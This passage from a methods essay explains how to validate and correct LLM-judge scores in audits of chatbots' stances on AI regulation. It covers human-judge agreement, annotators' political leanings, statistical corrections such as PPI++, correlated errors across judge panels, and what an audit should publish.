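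The human check also left out three of the ten audited models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All 200 answers came from models with downloadable weights. The judges agreed much less about the three omitted models, with any two judges placing an answer on the same side in 40% to 58% of cases, compared with 70% to 78% for the other models. Similar answers can lower a correlation, but they should also have led the judges to give the same score more often, and the judges did so less often. People might have found the three models' answers just as hard to label. Without human labels for these answers, the 0.85 is only weak evidence of how accurately the judges scored them.

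*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found weaker agreement between judges and humans, but on a harder test. The study measured how far 13 models shifted their answers when users revealed a political identity, an opinion, or both. Three judges scored each answer from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). The human check used 100 answers from the condition where users revealed both, because the judges agreed least there. Three volunteers from the team's lab, who had no part in the study, rated these answers from −3 to +3. The average human and judge ratings correlated at 0.626.

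With 100 answers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.73. Squaring the measured correlation of 0.626 gives 0.39, so the judges' scores account for about 39% of the variation in the human ratings. Some of the rest may be noise in the human ratings, but Fu and colleagues don't report how well the volunteers agreed with one another. A correlation between two different scales also can't show whether the judges' zero corresponds to what people consider neutral.

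Fu and colleagues avoid that last problem by reporting changes from a baseline instead of absolute positions. They assume that any bias in the judges is about the same in every condition and cancels out. This may not hold, since a judge could treat an answer differently when it echoes a user's emotional story. To test the assumption, they would need human labels from at least two conditions, and they have labels from only one.

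The 0.626 figure is high enough to support findings of large average shifts, such as a model moving several points towards the user's side, but too low to justify trusting the score of a single answer or the ranking of models with similar shifts. Fu and colleagues also advise caution about exact sizes and rankings in this condition. The figure probably understates the judges' accuracy in the easier conditions, but that is a guess.

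Neither study validates a judge for AI policy. AI isn't among the ten topics in *Framing the Narrative*. Technology is one of five policy areas in the study by Fu and colleagues, so the study has about 20 human-rated answers for all of technology.

### What a good overall figure can hide

Results from one task may not carry over to another. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human ratings, and measured how well 11 models matched those ratings, using kappa for categories and Spearman's rho for grades. GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.28 but ranged from 0.84 on a test of instruction following to −0.24 on a safety dataset, where it agreed with people less often than chance would predict. Human agreement on that dataset was also low, with a kappa of 0.27 between individual raters and the combined human rating.

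These models are two years old, so the numbers are out of date, but two patterns are still relevant to an audit of chatbots. The models' judgments matched people's better on human-written text than on machine-written text, and such an audit contains only machine-written text. They also matched non-experts' judgments better than experts', perhaps because non-experts rely more on surface features. Other differences between the datasets might explain these results, but the patterns suggest that a judge may match expert ratings of chatbot answers about AI less well than its published accuracy implies.

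Judges can make the same errors, so agreement among them can't replace a human check. Fu and colleagues found that their judges' rankings of the baseline answers correlated at 0.91 or more, but they didn't compare the judges' scores with human ratings.

Judges and human annotators can agree because they make the same mistake. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared how human experts and models from the GPT and Llama families labelled the politics of news articles. Both the experts' and the models' labels moved left when the tone towards Democratic politicians was positive, and right when the tone towards Republican ones was. The study attributes this to a shared expectation about which topics are partisan. Similarly, if an answer criticises OpenAI but doesn't mention rules, both the annotator and the judge might label it as favouring regulation, and their agreement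 would look like evidence that the label was right. A rubric that requires annotators to quote the sentence that takes a position would catch some of these cases.

A judge's errors can also be concentrated in one part of the data. Suppose a validation sample has 200 answers on ten topics, and the judge agrees with people on 80% of them. An auditor would see the same overall figure if the judge agreed with people on 83% of answers for nine topics and 50% for AI regulation. With 20 answers per topic, the margin of error for each topic is about 18 percentage points, so the auditor might well dismiss a low figure for AI regulation as bad luck.

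A single accuracy figure can also hide whether a model's errors lean to one side of an issue. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) report in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" news content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content, and often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning.

An auditor should therefore report the average of the judge's score minus the human score separately for each topic, each side of the debate and each developer's models. If the differences for single answers typically vary by 0.8 points, the auditor needs about 60 answers per group to estimate this average to within 0.2 points. Five developers would require 300 human-rated answers on AI regulation alone, more than either of the two stance studies collected across all its topics.

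### Annotators have opinions too

Most annotators recruited at random in the US will favour stricter rules for AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October poll in which 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports another October poll, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. If 12% of Americans want less regulation, a random panel of three has a 68% chance of including none of them.

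Hiring experts as annotators would change the mix of opinions. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. They found that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. An answer that gives equal space to benefits and harms could seem too gloomy to an expert and too rosy to a member of the public. The two groups had similar views on regulation, with 56% of experts and about six in ten adults more worried about too little regulation than too much. Experts' views also varied by workplace. Six in ten at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% at private companies.

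Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020), in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, tested whether annotators' opinions change the labels they give on another divisive subject. They asked 398 annotators whether statements from news articles agreed that global warming was a serious concern, disagreed or were neutral. Each of the 2,050 statements got eight ratings. The researchers expected sceptics to find the statements more alarmist than other people did, and so to choose "agree" more often.

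The results pointed that way, but the effect was small. Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as others to choose "agree" for a typical statement, so if others chose it 40% of the time, Republicans would choose it 42% of the time. The wording of the statements was a bigger problem. Alpha was only 0.54 to 0.64, mostly because of disagreements between neighbouring labels, and some statements received all three labels. One of these was "The global warming debate is over", which someone on either side could say. Short extracts from answers about AI risk would probably be ambiguous in the same way, so annotators should see the full answer.

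People's own opinions probably matter more when they rate slant or fairness. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions. But Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and they saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in the models of seven. A judge that matched the Democrats' ratings would have underestimated the slant by the Republicans' standard.

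None of these studies measured whether people's views on AI affect how they rate answers about AI. The global warming result suggests that stance labels would shift only slightly. An auditor should expect a larger effect on balance scores and test for it.

Annotators may also judge a text differently if they think a machine wrote it. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, collected 16,200 ratings in which people chose between a text by a person and one by a language model. Some of the texts were persuasive essays on controversial topics. Without labels, people couldn't tell which essay was which and chose the human one 48.9% of the time. With correct labels, that figure rose to 63.7%. When the researchers swapped the labels, it fell to 31.6%, so most people preferred the model's essay because they thought a person had written it.

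In a chatbot audit, a model wrote every answer, so this prejudice should largely cancel out when the auditor compares models. It could still lower all the human balance scores and make the judge look too generous. A reader who knows that a chatbot wrote an essay against AI licences might also find it self-serving and mark it down more than an essay in favour. The auditor could test this by telling only half of the annotators that the texts come from chatbots. The judge should get the same information as the annotators it is compared with. The judge prompt in IssueBench states that a language model wrote the text.

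### Whose labels to use

The simplest precaution is to recruit annotators with different opinions. A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would still lean heavily towards AI regulation, because 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in the Navigator Research poll wanted more of it. It works better to ask candidates directly about AI licences and hire as many opponents as supporters. Finding enough opponents takes some screening, since only about one American in eight wants less regulation.

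Without such quotas, the annotators of two existing datasets leaned left. According to *Voices in a Crowd* (2024), 46% of the global warming annotators were Democrats and 21.2% were Republicans. In a media bias dataset with 784 annotators, 44.3% leaned left and 26.7% leaned right. If the effect is as small as the one Luo and colleagues found, this imbalance hardly matters, because raising the Republicans' share to half would increase the proportion of "agree" labels by about 0.6 percentage points. The imbalance could matter a great deal for ratings of fairness.

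Averaging over a mixed panel can hide the fact that a judge's scores match those of one group. Suppose supporters of licences give an answer 3.4 out of 5 for balance, opponents give it 2.6, and the judge gives it 3.3. Compared with the human average of 3.0, the judge looks slightly too generous. Separate figures for each group would show that it rates balance almost exactly as supporters do. They would also show which findings don't depend on the raters' opinions, such as the slant that both parties saw in the US study. Separate figures cost more, because each group needs enough people for a reliable average. Andrew Hall, who worked on the US study, considered surveys of that size too expensive to repeat regularly.

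The auditor can also model the disagreement statistically. Luo and colleagues estimated how likely a typical annotator was to choose each label for a statement, along with each annotator's bias and how strongly it affected their choices. An answer might then count as 60% neutral and 40% in favour, and a judge that said "in favour" would lose less credit than on an answer everyone considered neutral. When the team trained a classifier on these probabilities instead of single labels, its accuracy improved. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) goes further and adjusts a language model to match individual annotators, arguing that people with different ideologies can read the same text differently.

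These models need a lot of data. Luo and colleagues collected 16,400 labels, with each annotator labeling 30 to 50 statements. The "typical" annotator is typical only of the people who took part, so a model fitted to a one-sided panel will produce one-sided estimates.

For stance labels on AI licences, a mixed panel of annotators and a single gold label per answer should be enough if the auditor checks whether supporters and opponents of licences label answers differently. Balance scores need separate results for each group. If the two groups disagree about whether an answer is fair, there is no single gold label for the judge to match, and the judge's measured accuracy will depend on which annotators the auditor hired.

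## Correcting scores and designing a fairer judging process

An auditor can use a few hundred human labels to check how accurate a judge is, and also to estimate what labels people would have given the thousands of answers that only the judge has scored. The simplest case is a yes-or-no label, such as "this answer opposes regulation".

### Correcting a yes-or-no label

A judge can miss answers that oppose regulation, and it can apply the label to answers that don't. Sensitivity is the share of opposing answers that the judge labels as opposing. Specificity is the share of all other answers that it labels as not opposing. Human labels decide which answers really oppose regulation. The rate the judge reports mixes correct and false labels:

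observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

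Suppose the judge labels 40% of a model's answers as opposing regulation, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. The corrected rate is 0.25 / 0.75, or 33%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 333 oppose regulation, and the judge finds 300 of them. It also mislabels 100 of the other 667, so a quarter of the 400 answers it labels as opposing regulation don't oppose it.

With these error rates, the judge's estimate of the share of answers that oppose regulation is too high when the true share is below 60% and too low when it is above 60%. These errors also shrink the differences between models, so a true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as 15.

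The correction for each model should use the judge's error rates on that model's answers. Suppose another developer's chatbot also has an observed rate of 40%, but its answers are worded more clearly, so the judge's specificity for them is 0.95. Its true rate is 0.35 / 0.85, or 41%. Using the same correction for both models would give 33% for each and hide the 8-point difference.

Applying the same correction to both models can also widen a false gap between them. If both models oppose regulation in a third of their answers, the judge will report 40% for the first and 33% for the second. Correcting both figures with the judge's error rates for the first model gives 33% and 24%, so the gap grows from 7 points to 9.

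### Prediction-powered inference

On a five-point stance scale, this approach needs a table of how often the judge gives each label to answers with each true label, and some of those combinations are rare. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that needs only the judge's average error on a random sample.

In the licence audit, the judge scored 4,900 answers and found a mean lean of −0.45. The auditor draws 200 of these answers at random and has people score them. Suppose the judge's scores on those 200 are 0.30 higher than the human ones on average, which means it reads the answers as more hostile to licences than people do. The auditor subtracts that error from the judge's overall mean:

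corrected mean = judge's mean − average of (judge's score − human score) in the sample

The corrected lean is −0.45 − 0.30 = −0.75. Its margin of error has to include the uncertainty in both terms. If the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across answers, the 200 human labels contribute a standard error of 0.057 and the judge's thousands of scores contribute 0.013. The 95% interval is −0.75 ± 0.11. Almost all of that width comes from the human labels, so having the judge score another 10,000 answers would hardly narrow it.

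The method makes no assumptions about how the judge works or why it errs. But a poor judge can make the interval wider than the human labels would on their own. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human mean in the sample + λ × (judge's mean on the unlabelled answers − judge's mean in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's scores. PPI++ uses the value that makes the interval narrowest, so a judge whose scores do little to predict the human scores gets little weight.

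The table shows the results of applying each method to the yes-or-no example, assuming people label a random 200 of the 4,900 answers. The margins follow from the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Expected result | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 40% | ±1.4 points |
| Human labels only | 33% | ±6.5 points |
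| Sensitivity and specificity | 33% | ±6.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 33% | ±5.2 points |
| PPI++ | 33% | ±4.6 points |

The raw rate, 40% ± 1.4 points, has by far the smallest margin of error but is the only wrong result.

The correction with sensitivity and specificity is no more precise here than estimating the true rate from the 200 labels alone. It uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, although a random sample also measures the true rate directly. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this correction in large samples, and that PPI++ is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no labels.

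Even with PPI++, 200 human labels are only about as informative as 400 would be without it, and an auditor shouldn't expect much more. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that Dorner and colleagues proved that no correction can cut the number of human labels by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the audited model.

The older correction is still useful when the labelled answers aren't a random sample of the audited ones, for instance because they come from an earlier audit. Lee and colleagues show that in this case prediction-powered inference can become biased, while the older correction remains valid if the judge's errors depend only on the true label. That condition fails if the judge treats developers differently, and an auditor can't rule this out without labelling some of each model's answers.

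### When a correction makes the result worse

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested these methods on exam questions with known answers. Two small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was correct. Based on the known answers, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

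| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One sensitivity and specificity for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate sensitivity and specificity | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. The error grew because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J, and dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the correction. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell which of Gemma's answers were right.

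PPI++ was the only method that clearly identified the better model, but it overstated that model's lead, and its interval did not contain the true value. When the judge is this poor, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human-labelled answers, so an unrepresentative sample of them may explain the error.

A shared correction also failed on the maths questions, where it looked safer. The difference in the judge's J between the two models could have been chance, and their true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Failing to find a difference in the judge's error rates therefore doesn't justify using the same rates for every model.

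Correcting each chatbot's score separately with 200 human labels would take 1,200 labels in an audit of six chatbots. Even then, with PPI++, the 8-point gap between 33% and 41% in the earlier example would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so a smaller gap could easily be noise.

### Estimating judge effects and audit results together

These corrections remove a judge's average error without explaining it. In *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, propose a statistical model that estimates the judges' habits and the audit's results at the same time. In its simplest useful form, every score depends on four terms:

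underlying score = average + grader + audited model + (grader × audited model)

A grader can be a person or a language-model judge. In the licence audit, the grader term would show whether a judge scores all answers as more hostile to licences than people do. The auditor wants the audited-model term, which measures how far each chatbot leans after allowing for who scored it. The last term measures any special treatment, such as a GPT judge placing GPT answers closer to neutral than other graders do. The auditor can add terms for topic or length to see whether they affect the scores.

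The underlying score is a continuous number, and the model estimates the cutpoints that divide it into labels from 1 to 5. This matters on a stance scale because the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 2 to 3. The analysis is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for every term. It can also treat people and judges as two groups and use data from the whole group to inform the estimates for each member, which helps when each annotator has labelled only a few answers.

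The model can also show why graders disagree. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which would normally suggest the ratings were useless. Alpha rose substantially when Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average leniency. Most of the disagreement therefore came from consistent differences in leniency, which, unlike random scoring, an auditor can correct.

All the examples use simulated data, so *Skewed Score* shows what the method can do rather than how well it works on real audits. The method also can't replace human labels, since an error that all the judges share would become part of every chatbot's result. Unlike prediction-powered inference, it depends on the auditor choosing suitable terms. It seems best to report a chatbot's lean with PPI++ and use this method to find where the judge goes wrong.

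### Two methods with guarantees

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) introduces CaLLM, which corrects individual pairwise verdicts. It starts from the judge's confidence that one answer is better. If a judge is 80% confident in a set of verdicts, people should agree with about 80% of them. CaLLM tries to make this true within every group of pairs, such as those where one answer is much longer or comes from the judge's own model family. This property is called multicalibration.

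CaLLM learns from pairs of answers that people have already compared. It combines the judge's confidence with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents how the two answers differ, and searches for kinds of pairs on which the judge is consistently overconfident or underconfident. It guarantees a limit on the remaining bias in any group whose pattern of errors the embedding captures, even if nobody has identified the group. The guarantee is stronger if users specify the group directly.

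On five datasets, CaLLM reduced the error linked to position by a median of 64%, to length by 60% and to model family by 46%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. The gains were largest on the biggest datasets, two of which have more than 50,000 human comparisons, so an auditor with a few hundred would probably see smaller gains. The guarantee is weaker for rare groups, and the method doesn't yet cover pointwise scores such as stance labels.

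CaLLM is designed to match human preferences, which is a problem when annotators hold strong views on the subject. If they prefer essays that argue for AI licences because they agree with the argument, CaLLM will make the judge favour those essays too.

Bias-bounded evaluation needs no human labels. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, start by making changes that shouldn't affect a score, such as reformatting an answer, and measuring how much the judge's scores move. They then pull all the scores towards a central value and add random noise. The result satisfies

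P(scores move by more than τ after such a change) ≤ δ

With τ at 0.5 and δ at 1%, the adjusted scores of four judges still correlated with the original rankings at 0.61 to 0.99.

This guarantee means that the scores are stable, but they may still be inaccurate. It covers the kinds of change that the auditor measured, and other kinds only if their effect is no larger. A judge that marks down every argument for licences by 0.3 points, however the text is formatted, could pass without any correction, and so would a method that gave every answer the same score. The noise also matters less than the description suggests. The theorem sets a maximum for it but no minimum, and the scores become more stable because the method moves them closer together. In an audit about AI, the method could limit the effect of formatting or wording, but the auditor would still need human labels to detect a bias for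 or against a position.

### What each design measure removes

Removing the names of the audited model and its maker eliminates the label effects in the experiments by Betley and colleagues and by Chae and colleagues. This takes almost no effort, so every audit should do it. A script should also delete sentences in which a chatbot introduces itself. But the companies an answer discusses, and a style familiar to the judge, can still affect the scores.

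Hiding the models' names doesn't make an answer's text any less familiar to a judge, and *Who Judges Matters* measured this familiarity. Judges from four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from those families, but no judge scored its own output. Answers from a judge's own family were about twice as predictable to it, token for token, as the others. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated preference for the judge's own family by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability caused the preference, since something else could make a text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge.

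The study compared how much support each model family's answers got from their own family's judge and from the other three judges. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for both Yi and Qwen, and 3.4 for Llama. The raw gap, which doesn't adjust for the quality of the answers, was 16 points for Qwen and about zero for Yi. These models date from 2024, so the figures may not apply to current judges.

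Showing each pair in both orders removes position bias from the average, but it can also understate real preferences, including family preference. *Who Judges Matters* counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. It found an average family preference of 6.7 points across all pairs and 21.1 points in the pairs with stable verdicts. The ties clearly diluted the effect, but 21.1 points isn't its true size, because the pairs with stable verdicts aren't a fair sample.

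A panel with judges from several developers can balance such preferences against each other. If it has one judge from each audited family, each family's scores get a boost from only one judge. With the figures above, Gemma's average score on a panel of four would rise by 2.1 points and Llama's by 0.9, which leaves Gemma an undeserved advantage of 1.2 points over Llama instead of the 8.4 from a Gemma judge alone. Panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates reached a different outcome from the balanced panel for 18.5% of pairs. An auditor could instead use only judges unrelated to any audited model, as Chalkidis did, but that becomes difficult when the audit covers all the major developers.

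#### Why a panel can't average away a shared error

Suppose three judges all read answers as 0.3 points too hostile to licences. Each also has an error of its own: +0.2 for one judge and −0.1 for each of the others. Their total errors are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, and the average is

(0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.3

The individual errors cancel out and the shared error remains.

Kohli measured shared errors in nine judges from seven developers. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which resembles labelling a stance as for, against or neutral. A hundred people had labelled each item. On the main dataset, the majority verdict of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. By the formula for correlated errors, the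 panel was equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges.

The dataset deliberately included many ambiguous items, so some of these "errors" were probably defensible readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to just 2.7 independent judges. Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same developer and 0.39 for judges from different developers, and the highest correlation (0.60) was between two from different developers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, except for one method that did better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority vote on another.

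#### Human review of disputed cases

Having people check only the answers on which the judges disagree can miss errors in the unanimous verdicts. In Kohli's main dataset, the judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, and their majority verdict was wrong on 36.9% of these. Human review of all 681 would have corrected about 250 errors. The unanimous verdicts on the other 319 items were wrong in 9.1% of cases, so about 29 errors would have remained.

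Those remaining errors may matter even if they are few, because they can all skew scores in the same direction. In about half of the cases where all nine judges were wrong, they reported a contradiction where people saw none. If every judge on a panel classified cautious support for AI licences as neutral, reviewing only the disputed cases would never reveal the mistake.

The auditor should therefore also have people label a random sample of the unanimous cases. After weighting the two groups, as in any stratified sample, the auditor can estimate the panel's average error across the whole audit.

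Some systems let a judge abstain when it is unsure. Feuer and colleagues describe one, *Trust or Escalate*, that guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people on the cases it decides. An audit can't just leave out the undecided answers. If most of them are hedged warnings about AI risk, averaging only the decided ones will make the chatbot look more dismissive of that risk than it is.

### What an audit should publish

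Other researchers should be able to replace the judge, the rubric or the correction and see whether the conclusion changes. They need the full text of every prompt and answer to do this, along with the exact version of the audited model, its system prompt and the date the answers were collected. It may be impossible to collect the same answers again, because companies change and retire models.

The auditor should also publish each verdict separately, along with the judge's version, settings and complete instructions. For pairwise comparisons, this means publishing both verdicts and the order of the answers for each, because an average would hide reversals. If the judge gives probabilities, the auditor should include them so that others can try alternatives to a threshold such as the 0.5 that Anthropic uses. The published data should also include refusals and unreadable outputs.

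Human labels are the most expensive part of the data and the easiest to reuse. If the auditor releases them, other researchers can run a new judge on the same answers and correct its scores without recruiting new annotators. The released file should contain every annotator's original labels and each answer's probability of being sampled, which is needed to calculate the weights. It should also include each annotator's views on AI regulation, without revealing their identity, so that others can compare the labels given by supporters and opponents of regulation.

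Fiedler recommends stating whether a figure is raw or corrected, which method produced it, and whether the models share a correction. The report should give sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and explain which sources of error the interval covers. *Who Judges Matters* also recommends reporting the reversal rate and the results under different panels. The auditor should choose the correction before seeing the results, because different methods can put different models ahead.

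In the licence audit, the entry for one chatbot might read: "This model opposed regulation in 33% of its answers, ± 4.6 points. We corrected this rate with PPI++, using 200 random human labels for this model. The judge's raw rate was 40%, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 (J = 0.75). The interval accounts for the sampling of answers and human labels, but not for changes in the judge between runs."
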